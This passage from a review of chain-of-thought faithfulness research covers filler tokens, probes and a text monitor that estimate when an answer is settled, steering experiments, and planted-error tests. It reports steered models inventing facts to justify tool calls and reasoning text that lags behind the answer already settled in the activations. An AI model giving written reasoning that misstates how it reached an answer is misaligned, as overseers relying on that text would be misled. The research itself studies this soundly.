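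With filler, the same values appeared in the same order through the layers, but across many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value became readable just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler spreads out the model's ordinary single-pass computation and does little that resembles a written derivation. This agrees with the theory, in which filler adds width but almost no depth. Filler can still help with a four-step chain if the model already has enough layers for the steps and its mistakes have another cause.

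DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were not trained to write long chains of thought, so they may not be typical of reasoning models. But Kimi K2.5, which was, also improved from 31% to 46% on the equation problems when the researchers suppressed its thinking. All the tasks had intermediate values that a single word or number could express. The logit lens would probably miss a half-formed plan or a vague comparison between two options.

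### Recalling one fact through another

Another way to test silent reasoning is to ask a two-hop question, which the model can answer only by first working out another fact. For example, to give the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, the model must first recall that the capital is Chandigarh, which makes the answer h. Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions rose from 61% without filler to 70% with it, and Kimi K2's rose from 69% to 75%.

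Models often fail such questions even when they can recall both facts separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which the network retrieved the linking fact (here, Chandigarh) correctly, but its later layers failed to use it. Limited depth may be part of the reason, because the network may retrieve the first fact only after the layers that could look up the second. In a 2024 experiment that Brauer and colleagues describe, Biran and colleagues copied results from late layers back into early ones, which corrected up to 66% of the answers that a model had got wrong. Writing "Chandigarh" in a chain of thought would similarly make the linking fact available to the early layers.

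A correct answer doesn't prove that the model went through both hops, though. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the words of a question can together trigger recall of later facts without the model having worked out the earlier ones. The paper calls the result an "intuition-like signal" that can affect the answer, and finds that it has more influence in weaker models and on questions with more hops. If so, some correct multi-hop answers that seem to come from silent deliberation are closer to educated guesses.

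Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, put all the facts in the prompt so that the model didn't have to remember any. Three sentences each give a person's birth year, and three more each say that a new person was born in the same year as someone already mentioned. The model then has to give the birth year of one of the new people. He trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters, and none reliably beat guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained nothing else, but lost most of that advantage when he added 500 tokens of background text.

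These 8-billion-parameter models have 32 layers, which should be plenty for two lookups, so a lack of depth probably isn't the explanation. Allen-Zhu attributes the result to the training data and recommends including reasoning examples from early in training. His models were much smaller than DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, and he tested them before the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so the results don't show what a leading commercial model can do in a direct answer. They do suggest that a model has to learn silent reasoning, and that adding layers doesn't automatically produce even very short chains of it.

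### What would settle the question

The two most informative filler experiments used different models and tasks. Baherwani and colleagues hid the question from the filler in Qwen3-235B during multiplication, while Brauer and colleagues transplanted results in models doing sums and equations. Running both tests on the same problems would show whether their findings conflict. If hiding the question from the filler removed DeepSeek V3's 30-point gain on equations, that would be good evidence the gain came from work on the question. If the gain survived, the intermediate results at the filler positions would matter much less than they seem to.

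To find out how many dependent steps a model can do, researchers would need to vary a problem's depth separately from its length. Six operations can form a chain, where each uses the previous result, or a tree such as ((a + b) × (c + d)) − ((e + f) × g), which takes only three dependent steps. If depth is what limits direct answers, models should do much worse on the chain than on the tree, even when the numbers are the same size and chosen at random to rule out memorised answers.

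A low score on the chain could mean that the model has too few layers or that it has had too little practice. Training it on similar problems without letting it write would help to distinguish the two. If accuracy rises steadily on longer and longer chains, the problem was lack of practice. If accuracy stops improving at a certain chain length, and that length is greater in models with more layers, as it was in the small networks that He and colleagues trained, the model has reached its limit.

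Only the companies that make GPT, Claude and Gemini can look inside those models. Outsiders can measure how often GPT-5.5 gets a nested sum right, but they can't transplant its internal results or use a probe to check whether the answer was already there before it began reasoning.

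## When the answer is settled during the written reasoning

With an open model, researchers can stop the chain of thought partway through, see what the model would answer at that point, and examine its activations. They can then estimate when the answer was settled, which is the best clue to whether the written reasoning helped produce it.

### Three ways to date a decision

To force an answer, the researcher inserts the marker that ends the model's thinking and adds the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", which the model then has to complete. Repeating this after each sentence of the reasoning gives a series of answers, starting with the one the model gives with no reasoning. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher can also read the probability the model assigns to each option.

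A probe predicts the eventual answer from the activations so far, without interrupting the chain of thought. Goodfire tested probes on DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, using questions with four options. A probe that read only one token's activations at a time predicted the model's final choice only 32% of the time, while one that learned to weigh the activations of all the tokens so far predicted it 88% of the time.

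A probe might work out part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To check, Goodfire trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. This is weak reassurance, because that probe would have scored near chance whether or not probes can work out answers themselves, since random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions.

The third method uses only the text. A second language model, called a monitor, reads the question and the chain so far and predicts which answer the first model will choose. Goodfire used Gemini 2.5 Flash and told it not to solve the question itself, not to treat the mention of an option as a preference, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning. The monitor's predictions therefore show when a careful reader could tell which answer the model would choose.

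Suppose a model has to choose the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 from the options 7, 21, 33 and 147. The results below are invented to show how the three methods can give different estimates of when the answer is settled in the same chain of reasoning.

| Latest sentence in the chain | Forced answer | Probe's best guess | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 (40%) | N/A |
| Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves 147. | 21 | 21 (60%) | N/A |
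| Dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21. | 21 | 21 (92%) | N/A |
| 21 divides 147, so the answer is 21. | 21 | 21 (99%) | 21 |
| Check: 21 × 51 = 1071 and 21 × 22 = 462. | 21 | 21 (99%) | 21 |

Forced answering places the decision at the first division, the probe at the second if the researcher requires 90% confidence, and the monitor at the third. All three methods place the decision before the final check.

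The dates differ because the methods measure different things. Forced answering shows what the model can answer if someone stops it, and this model may have worked out 21 only because it was interrupted. A probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, whether or not the model goes on to use it. The monitor shows only what the text has revealed.

Cutting the chain short can also disrupt the model. In two smaller models Goodfire tested, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers matched the eventual answer less often in the second half of the chain than in the first, while the probes stayed accurate. Goodfire suggests that the interrupted model gives whatever answer looks plausible from its unfinished reasoning.

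### Recall questions and hard questions

Goodfire applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The four-option multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer was right.

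On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answering were highly accurate from the beginning of the chain, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. For DeepSeek-R1, probes predicted the answer better than chance while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started close to chance and improved together as the chain went on.

Goodfire summarises the difference between the probe and the monitor as a performativity rate. The researchers divide each chain into 20 equal parts, measure the accuracy of the probe and the monitor in each part, and fit a smooth curve to each set of results. The rate is the average difference between the slopes of the two curves. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over the chain while the monitor's rises from 30% to 95%, the slopes are about 0.15 and 0.65, and the rate is about 0.5. A rate near zero means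 that the text reveals the answer at the same pace as the activations do.

| | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very large for DeepSeek-R1 but only about twofold for gpt-oss-120b, which often seemed to be ahead of its text even on hard questions. The measure compares slopes, so the rate would be zero even if the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.012 therefore doesn't mean that its text kept pace with its activations from the start. Goodfire reports that the probe and forced answering were still somewhat ahead on GPQA-Diamond. The size of the gap also depends on how cautious the monitor is, and Goodfire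 told it to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

The probes were trained only on MMLU questions, so they might have done worse early in GPQA chains because the questions were unfamiliar. Over whole chains, they predicted DeepSeek-R1's GPQA answers 68% of the time and gpt-oss-120b's only 51%. But forced answering involves no training and shows the same contrast between the two tests, so the difference is probably real. We can't tell from two tests whether it comes from difficulty or subject matter.

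Goodfire's researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with four smaller models that had learned to reason from it, using the same MMLU-Redux questions. In the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, probes for the answer started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. In the full DeepSeek-R1, they were accurate almost immediately. This fits the view that when the answer is settled depends on how difficult the question is for the particular model.

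### What backtracking indicates

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider", and readers may take this as a sign that the model hasn't made up its mind. Goodfire had the monitor label every step in which a model backtracked, questioned something or had a sudden realisation, then compared chains in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout with all the others. About two-fifths of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains met this threshold.

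The confident chains contained 2.0 backtracking steps per 100 reasoning steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. Backtracking is evidence that a model is uncertain about a question, but models whose activations pointed to one answer throughout still backtracked about half as often as uncertain ones. The claim in the paper's abstract that backtracking occurs "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's confidence shifts a lot is therefore too strong.

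Goodfire also checked whether individual reversals in the text coincide with changes in the probe's confidence, with inconsistent results. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration in the ten steps after such a change as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the written reversal seemed to come before the change in confidence, and the results varied considerably with the length of the window. So a "wait" in the text indicates something about how hard the model found the question, but it doesn't show when the model changed its answer.

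Two of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains show the extremes. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe was over 90% confident in one option throughout. The other question asked what a short print command would output in Python 3. At first, the probe's top answer was one that follows the rules of Python 2, and its confidence in that answer reached 90% after the model had discussed each option. At step 38, the model turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

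The Python chain is a single example, but it affects how to interpret all the others. If a researcher had stopped the model at step 37, they would have found an easily read, high-confidence answer that the model was about to change.

### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning starts

The strongest claims of early commitment come from probes applied before the model has written anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and no reasoning mode. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about soldiers at Iwo Jima using an iPhone contains an anachronism.

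They built their probe by averaging the activations at the last token of the prompt over all the questions the model went on to answer "yes", doing the same for "no", and subtracting one average from the other. This gives a direction in the model's activations, and the probe measures how closely a new question's activations line up with it. The score below is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

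| Task | Probe score before any reasoning | Change in accuracy from writing a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10 to +12 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1 to +3 points |
| Judging whether sports sentences are plausible | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7 to +11 points |
| Deducing the order of three objects | 0.688 to 0.878 | 0 to +24 points |

The probes did worst on the deduction task, where most of the models gained from writing out their reasoning. When a model has to work out the deduction in writing, there is less information about the answer for the probes to detect before it starts.

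Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the answer by adding it to the model's activations as the model wrote, a technique called steering. Steering towards "yes" or "no" often reversed the answer, and more often than equally strong steering in a random direction. The reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer. One model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi taking a free throw, but when steered, it wrote that he was a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then gave an answer that contradicted them.

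However, the researchers kept pushing at every token, including those in the final answer. They acknowledge that some of the effect may have come from directly influencing the choice of the last word, which would not require the model to have decided in advance. In separate tests, they replaced the reasoning with a misleading argument, which often overturned answers that a probe could read beforehand. They describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model already has an answer but an argument can change it.

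Cox and colleagues' results were weaker in a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering hardly changed any answers. They suspect that training models to reason moves more of the decision into the written text. If so, their main results describe older models better than the reasoning models most people now get answers from.

### Decisions about using a tool

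In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did find early decisions in reasoning models. They studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. A probe applied just before the first reasoning token scored above 0.9 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale for both models on both sets of test requests. Its score was lower about 5% of the way into the chain but nearly perfect by the end.

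Whether a model will use a tool is unusually easy to predict from the prompt. In one of the test sets, some requests come with no tools and others with unsuitable ones. A probe could score well by recognising these features, even if the model had not yet drawn any conclusion from them. The early reading agreed with the reading at the end of the chain more than 80% of the time, so a fair number of decisions may also have changed along the way.

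Steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions at the strongest setting, depending on the model, the test set and the direction of the push. A push of similar size taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it noted that the tool didn't play music, reasoned that it must need to set the volume, and set it to 100.

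This kind of rationalisation was common. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered replies, and in one set of tests they agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen3-4B's reversed decisions. In 53 of these, the steered model invented facts or intentions to support using the tool.

In the same experiment, Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with thinking turned on, which fits badly with treating the reasoning as narration. On one test set, the strongest push towards using a tool reversed 62% of decisions with thinking and 29% without. If the decision was final before the reasoning began, the reasoning shouldn't have made it so much easier to reverse. The model may have used its own text, so that each sentence it wrote while it was being steered made the next more likely to go the same way. The difference may also have arisen because the researchers applied the push at every token, so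 longer responses received more of it.

### How often answers change along the way

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning and counted how often it changed. In their main result, Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions. This figure combines four tasks on which the model behaved very differently, and the pattern was similar in the other models.

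| Task | Qwen3-4B: answer never changed | Range over all models and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59% | 50% to 68% |
| Questions with a numerical answer | 19% | 8% to 31% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 54% to 88% |
| Choosing a tool from a list | 98% | 87% to 99% |

A model can often choose the right tool, or the right letter out of four, without any working. On mathematics questions that require a number, it usually changes its first answer as it reasons. This happened even though Datta and colleagues kept only numerical questions whose correct answer is a single token, which made them fairly favourable to guessing.

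The raw counts include brief changes, in which a model switches to another answer for up to three sentences and then switches back. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, most of the models did this an average of one to six times per chain. Datta and colleagues regard these changes as noise and provide smoothed results that ignore any answer that doesn't last. But the changes could instead be moments when the model seriously considered an alternative, and forced answering can't distinguish this from noise.

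An answer that stays the same throughout the reasoning can still be wrong. Datta and colleagues also tested the model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and it answered only 5% correctly. Its answer never changed on 39% of the questions, so the great majority of those unchanging answers must have been wrong. The reasoning didn't produce or correct those wrong answers.

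Qwen3-4B wrote an average of about 760 more tokens after it last changed its answer. On numerical questions, gpt-oss-20b wrote about 307 tokens after its last change at medium effort and 824 at high effort, and the share of its reasoning that came after the last change rose from 25% to 40%. A good part of the text added by a larger thinking budget may therefore come after the model has settled on its answer.

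Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, ask when a model settles on its answer to problems that clearly require reasoning. They excluded every chain whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removes the easy cases that account for much of the evidence above. They then made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning, recorded its confidence in that answer, and looked for the sentence that raised this confidence the most.

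They call this sentence the commitment boundary, and it is often very sharp. When gpt-oss-20b worked through competition mathematics, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Most chains had no firm answer before the boundary and the final answer after it. In the GCD example, the boundary might be the sentence that produces the remainder 21.

Before the boundary, many chains reached one or more temporary answers that were confident but wrong. The model gave these answers an average probability of 0.69, so a researcher who stopped there might easily have mistaken one for a decision. Chains with temporary answers averaged about 688 tokens, compared with about 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. When the model attempted the same problem again, it tended to try the same temporary answers at similar points. This is good evidence that written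 reasoning can involve real changes of mind.

After the boundary, the forced answer hardly changed, although the model kept writing phrases of doubt and rechecking its work. Scalena and colleagues call this part of the chain epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. In a separate test, altering numbers after the boundary had much less effect than altering them before it. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the chain in Google's gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the problems.

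Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the difficulty of the task. This may conflict with Goodfire's findings only because the two groups studied different questions. Goodfire found early answers mainly on questions that a model can answer from memory, and Scalena and colleagues removed most of these. Difficulty may determine whether a model needs to reason in writing at all, while its training determines how long it keeps writing after it has settled on an answer.

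### What stopping early saves

If the answer has settled, a developer could stop the model there and avoid generating the remaining text. Stopping early also tests the methods for dating when the answer settled, because stopping at the right point shouldn't make the model less accurate. In the results below, a probe's output determines when the model stops.

| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Effect on accuracy |
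|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 68% | Keeps 97% of its original accuracy |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 50% | Keeps 97% of its original accuracy |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 38% | Loses 1.4 percentage points |
| Qwen3-4B, numerical answers | 41% | Loses 2.6 percentage points |
| Qwen3-4B, numerical answers, stopping sooner | 52% | Loses 9.0 percentage points |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 39% | Keeps 89% of its original accuracy |
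| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500, stopping later | 26% | Keeps 98% of its original accuracy |

The first two rows of the table are from Goodfire, the next three from Datta and colleagues, and the last two from Scalena and colleagues. Goodfire's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, while the figures in the table are for particular confidence thresholds. In Goodfire's version, the probe also supplies the answer, so the model never gives its own. The losses on numerical questions are multiples of 1.28 points, which implies a test of only about 78 questions, so a loss of 2.6 points means two more wrong answers.

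In the same experiments, when Datta and colleagues stopped Qwen3-4B's reasoning almost immediately, its accuracy fell by about 15 points on multiple-choice questions and about 60 on numerical ones. A model can therefore depend heavily on the early part of its reasoning even when much of the later text is unnecessary.

The right stopping point is hard to find on unfamiliar problems. Scalena and colleagues trained their probe on competition mathematics and used it on logic puzzles, where it saved only 6% of gpt-oss-20b's tokens and reduced accuracy from 97% to 86%. The probe probably stopped some chains before the model had solved the puzzle. On new kinds of problem, it fired before the boundary in up to a fifth of gpt-oss-20b's chains.

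Scalena and colleagues also warn against calling the remaining text useless. Their method measures only its effect on the forced answer, and the text might still help the model judge how confident to be or answer a follow-up question. A model that reaches the same "21" with a shorter chain may therefore be less able to judge whether 21 is right.

### Whether a readable answer is a decision

The argument for early commitment is that if an answer is detectable, the model has already decided. This argument has three gaps. The detected answer may be a first guess, the model may not use it, or the model may use it but still be able to revise it.

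The evidence for revision is the strongest of the three. Python 3 led DeepSeek-R1 to change an answer that had 90% confidence, gpt-oss-20b reached confident answers on mathematics problems and later dropped them, and most numerical answers in the experiments by Datta and colleagues changed at least once. In all these cases, an early answer would have wrongly predicted the final one. Early answers to recall questions are much more stable, but this could be because the first guess was good and held up when the model checked it.

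There is less evidence about whether models use the answer a probe finds. The clearest possible example of a model not using it is gpt-oss-20b's judgement of anachronisms. Cox and colleagues could read the answer before the reasoning began but could barely change it by steering. This may only reflect a weakness in the steering method. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering experiments because it sends each token through only some parts of the network, which requires a different technique.

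Existing steering experiments can't resolve this question because they steer the model throughout its response. A better test would intervene only once, before the reasoning starts. The researcher would choose questions that the model usually gets right with a chain of thought and wrong without one. They would use a probe to find the model's early answer, then replace the activations that represent it with those for a different answer. Forcing the model to answer at different points in its reasoning would then show how its answer developed.

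If the answer was already settled, the replacement should remain through to the final answer, and the reasoning should change to support it. If the early answer was only a first guess, the first few forced answers should match the replacement, but the model should then reason its way back to the answer it would have given without it. If the model never used the replaced information, neither the forced answers nor the final one should change. A replacement of the same size from an unrelated question would show how much of any effect came from the disturbance itself.

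Running the same test on recall questions, by planting a wrong first answer, would show whether a stable early answer is fixed or has just not been challenged. Observing the chain can't show this, because the model's reasoning on those questions normally agrees with its first answer. If the model reasoned its way from the planted answer back to the right one, that would mean it had been checking its first answers all along, even in chains where the check changed nothing.

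## Whether changing the written steps changes the answer

Editing the written steps, as in the earlier example of changing the remainder 147 to 149, directly tests whether they helped produce the answer. Finding the answer in the model's activations before the text states it doesn't show this. A step is load-bearing if changing it changes the answer. The most convincing result is a new answer that follows from the altered step, since any disturbance might change the answer of an unsure model.

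### The first tests

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced the best-known version of this test, in which the researchers planted mistakes in the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model. In one question, 30% of a made-up people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the share of the whole population with at least four. It multiplied the two percentages and chose the right option, 7.2%. The researchers then had another model change the 24% to 20% in the written reasoning. When the first model continued from there, it calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

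The model calculated 6% from the altered number, so it clearly used the altered text. But 6% is slightly closer to 7.2% than to 4.67%. If the model had picked the nearest option, its answer would have stayed the same, and the test would not have detected its reliance on the text.

Mistakes planted in the model's written reasoning changed about 52% of its answers to algebra word problems, 31% of its answers to logic questions and only 7% of its answers to easy school science questions, averaged over the possible positions of the mistake. Without written reasoning, the model scored 28%, 42% and 96% on these tests, so mistakes had the most effect on the test where it scored lowest without it. On the logic questions, though, writing out its reasoning improved its accuracy by only one percentage point, so an answer can depend on written reasoning that does little to make it more accurate.

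The researchers also reworded the model's chains without changing their content, and accuracy stayed about the same. This suggests that the model was using the meaning of the steps, not a hidden pattern in the wording.

To study the effect of model size, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, which takes less compute than editing the chain. On seven of eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often than a 13-billion-parameter one. They took this as a sign that larger models produce less faithful reasoning.

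This measure partly reflects accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time both with and without a chain must give matching answers to at least 90% of the questions, whatever the chain contributed. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović repeated the comparison on open models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024). They found that small models often gave matching answers because they favoured a particular letter. To correct for this, they divided the rate of matching answers by how often the model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score followed accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), while the original score hardly did (0.025).

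The correction itself creates some of that relationship. With four options, a model that always picks A scores 100% ÷ 100%, or 1. A model that is always right scores about 100% ÷ 25%, or 4, because the right answer keeps its letter in a quarter of the shuffles. The high R² is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but matching answers still don't show that a model ignored its chain. The objection is also weaker against the planted-mistake test, which compares two written chains.

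### Three responses to a planted error

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a planted-mistake test on three much smaller open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They then altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue.

In one problem, a girl has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The model wrote 5 + 3 = 8, and Jia and Mu changed this step to say that she buys 7 more, for a total of 5 + 7 = 12. If the model continues with 8 as though the error weren't there, they call it silent bypass. If it writes that the problem gives 3, not 7, and recalculates, they call it self-correction. If it continues with 12, they call it error propagation, the only one of the three that changes the final answer.

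The table shows their results for Google's Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K (school math word problems), MMLU (a knowledge test) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Questions | Accuracy before editing | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

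Jia and Mu conclude that the model's answer comes to depend on its written reasoning as questions get harder for it. This resembles the difference in early commitment between MMLU and the graduate-level GPQA questions. Early errors were also more likely to propagate than late ones. Across all three sets, 33.5% of errors a quarter of the way through the chain propagated, compared with 22.5% of those three-quarters of the way through.

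### Separating difficulty from the type of edit

The results in the table aren't directly comparable because the kind of edit differed between datasets. On GSM8K the researchers altered numbers and arithmetic signs, while on the other two sets they inserted false statements in words, such as a claim that a wrong option is clearly right. To separate the effect of the edit from that of the dataset, they tried both kinds of edit on GSM8K and on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. These are the rates of error propagation.

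| Type of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or sign | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of edit changed more answers on the harder problems, which supports the conclusion about difficulty. But on those problems, the type of edit also made a very large difference. Jia and Mu's statistical model attributes 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of edit. This split is misleading because the multistep arithmetic data behind it include only altered numbers. The model therefore attributes the whole 64.5% rate of changed answers to difficulty, although the rate on the same task drops to 18.6% when the edit is in words.

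The comparison of 29 MMLU subjects is better evidence, because the question format and the kinds of edit were the same throughout. Errors propagated in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where Gemma answers 93% of questions correctly, and in 52.2% of cases in college mathematics, where it answers 36% correctly.

Even here, lucky guesses may explain part of the difference. A model that knows about 15% of the answers and guesses the rest at random among four options would score about 36%, and more than half of its right answers would be guesses. An edit could change a guess even if the model had never relied on the original step. Jia and Mu found that continuations reused more of the edit's distinctive words when the error propagated, but on MMLU the shares were only 3.8% when it did and 1.9% when it didn't. A better control would be to reword a step without changing its meaning and count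 how often the answer changes.

Two people independently labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations. They always agreed with each other about whether an error had propagated, and they matched the automatic labels on this in 96.2% of cases. But they often chose silent bypass where the automatic label was self-correction, so the split between those two columns in the first table isn't reliable.

The larger problem is in BIG-Bench Hard, where the scoring software misread correct answers in 14 of the 35 continuations that the paper had labelled as error propagation. In a random sample of 25 BIG-Bench Hard continuations, the propagation rate was 24% by human labels and 44% by the paper's labels, so the 40.9% in the table is probably much too high. The human rate was 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks is unchanged, but the gap between BIG-Bench Hard (6 of 25 cases) and MMLU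 (4 of 27) could easily be chance. The multistep arithmetic result is probably more reliable because the software only has to compare numbers, though the human check didn't include the altered-number cases.

### What it means to ignore an error

A model that ignores a planted error may be doing what its user would want. In the apple problem, the question still says that the girl buys 3 apples, so a model can use the question to get 8 despite the altered step. Counting this as evidence that the written reasoning did not contribute to the answer mistakes sound error correction for unfaithfulness.

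Silent bypass also doesn't show that the model could have answered without writing. The model keeps writing out steps after the altered sentence, and if it calculates 5 + 3 again on the next line, it is still relying on text other than that sentence.

The test can also exaggerate a model's reliance on its reasoning, because the model wouldn't have written the edited chain itself. On MMLU, confidently asserting that a wrong option was right changed 31% of Gemma's answers, while contradicting a premise changed only 8.5%. Some of these models may have been deferring to a stated answer without following any reasoning. Similarly, when the researchers inserted a firm statement of a wrong answer on GSM8K, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B usually treated the problem as finished, and 97.7% of its continuations were empty. Jia and Mu classed the empty continuations as error propagation but left them out of their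 headline results.

The artificial setting matters less for some uses. Jia and Mu point out that models increasingly work with text they didn't write, such as a tool's output or another model's reasoning. For those uses, the practical question is whether a model accepts a planted error, which is different from whether it normally relies on its own steps.

Changing a model's activations instead of its written steps avoids showing it strange text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about invented words and asked it to follow two to six links from one word to the next, writing each one down. When they replaced a written link with another word, the answer changed to the one the new word led to in 88.2% of cases. They then kept the original text and replaced the activations at that word with activations from a run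 in which the model had written the other word. The answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations at an unrelated position.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing exaggerates how much the steps matter, especially on easy problems. The gap between editing text and changing activations was 20 points on problems with two links and under 7 on problems with six. But changing activations may understate the effect. The researchers replaced them at only one layer, so the layers below still held the original word, and later passes could use it. Even when they changed the underlying fact in the prompt by the same method, only 83% of answers changed as predicted. By either method, the answer depended on most of the written links.

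### Steps that look important

Du and colleagues leave the chain unaltered and restart the model from points within it. They measure how much a step matters by comparing how often the model reaches its original answer from just before the step and from just after it. Two steps that look almost equally useful to a reader can have different effects. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which made no difference to the outcome. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised its chance of reaching its original answer from about 52% to 94%.

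Steps that changed the chance by more than ten percentage points were fairly rare, but almost every response to AIME problems contained at least one. Responses to easier problems were less likely to contain one, which again fits the view that written reasoning matters more on hard questions. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify the important steps from the text, the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Training a model for the task helped considerably with wrong answers and much less with right ones.

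However, an answer can depend on a step even if the step makes no difference by this measure. A model that always does Euclid's divisions correctly will write 147 again if a researcher restarts it just before that line, but changing the number could still make the answer wrong. So the rarity of important steps in this experiment doesn't conflict with the high rates that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found by changing the steps.

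Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, check whether a model depends on the steps that appear to support its answer. They map which earlier steps logically justify each later one, then estimate how much the model's predictions also depend on the rest of the text. The model tended to be less certain of answers that depended more on text outside their apparent support, but those answers weren't consistently more or less accurate. This measure therefore doesn't appear to simply track accuracy, unlike the corrected score that Bentham and colleagues criticise.

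### Larger models and different training

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their reasoning. Xin (2026) found the opposite in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* Xin's task starts with four letters in four numbered boxes, and each step swaps the contents of two boxes. The model writes the full arrangement after every swap. If the boxes hold B, A, C, D, Xin might change the written line to C, A, B, D. If the next step swaps boxes 3 and 4, a model relying on the altered line should write C, A, D, B instead of the correct B, A, D, C.

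Xin tested 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered arrangement to the end in 16% to 18% of cases, while the largest did so in 97% to 100%. The rate also rose with size in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

The two studies probably got different results because they used different tasks. A large model could answer many of Lanham and colleagues' questions well without writing anything. On Xin's task, no model did better than guessing without written steps once there were four or more swaps, as expected from the argument about limited serial depth. A larger model may therefore rely less on its written steps for questions it can answer without them, and use them more consistently on tasks that require them.

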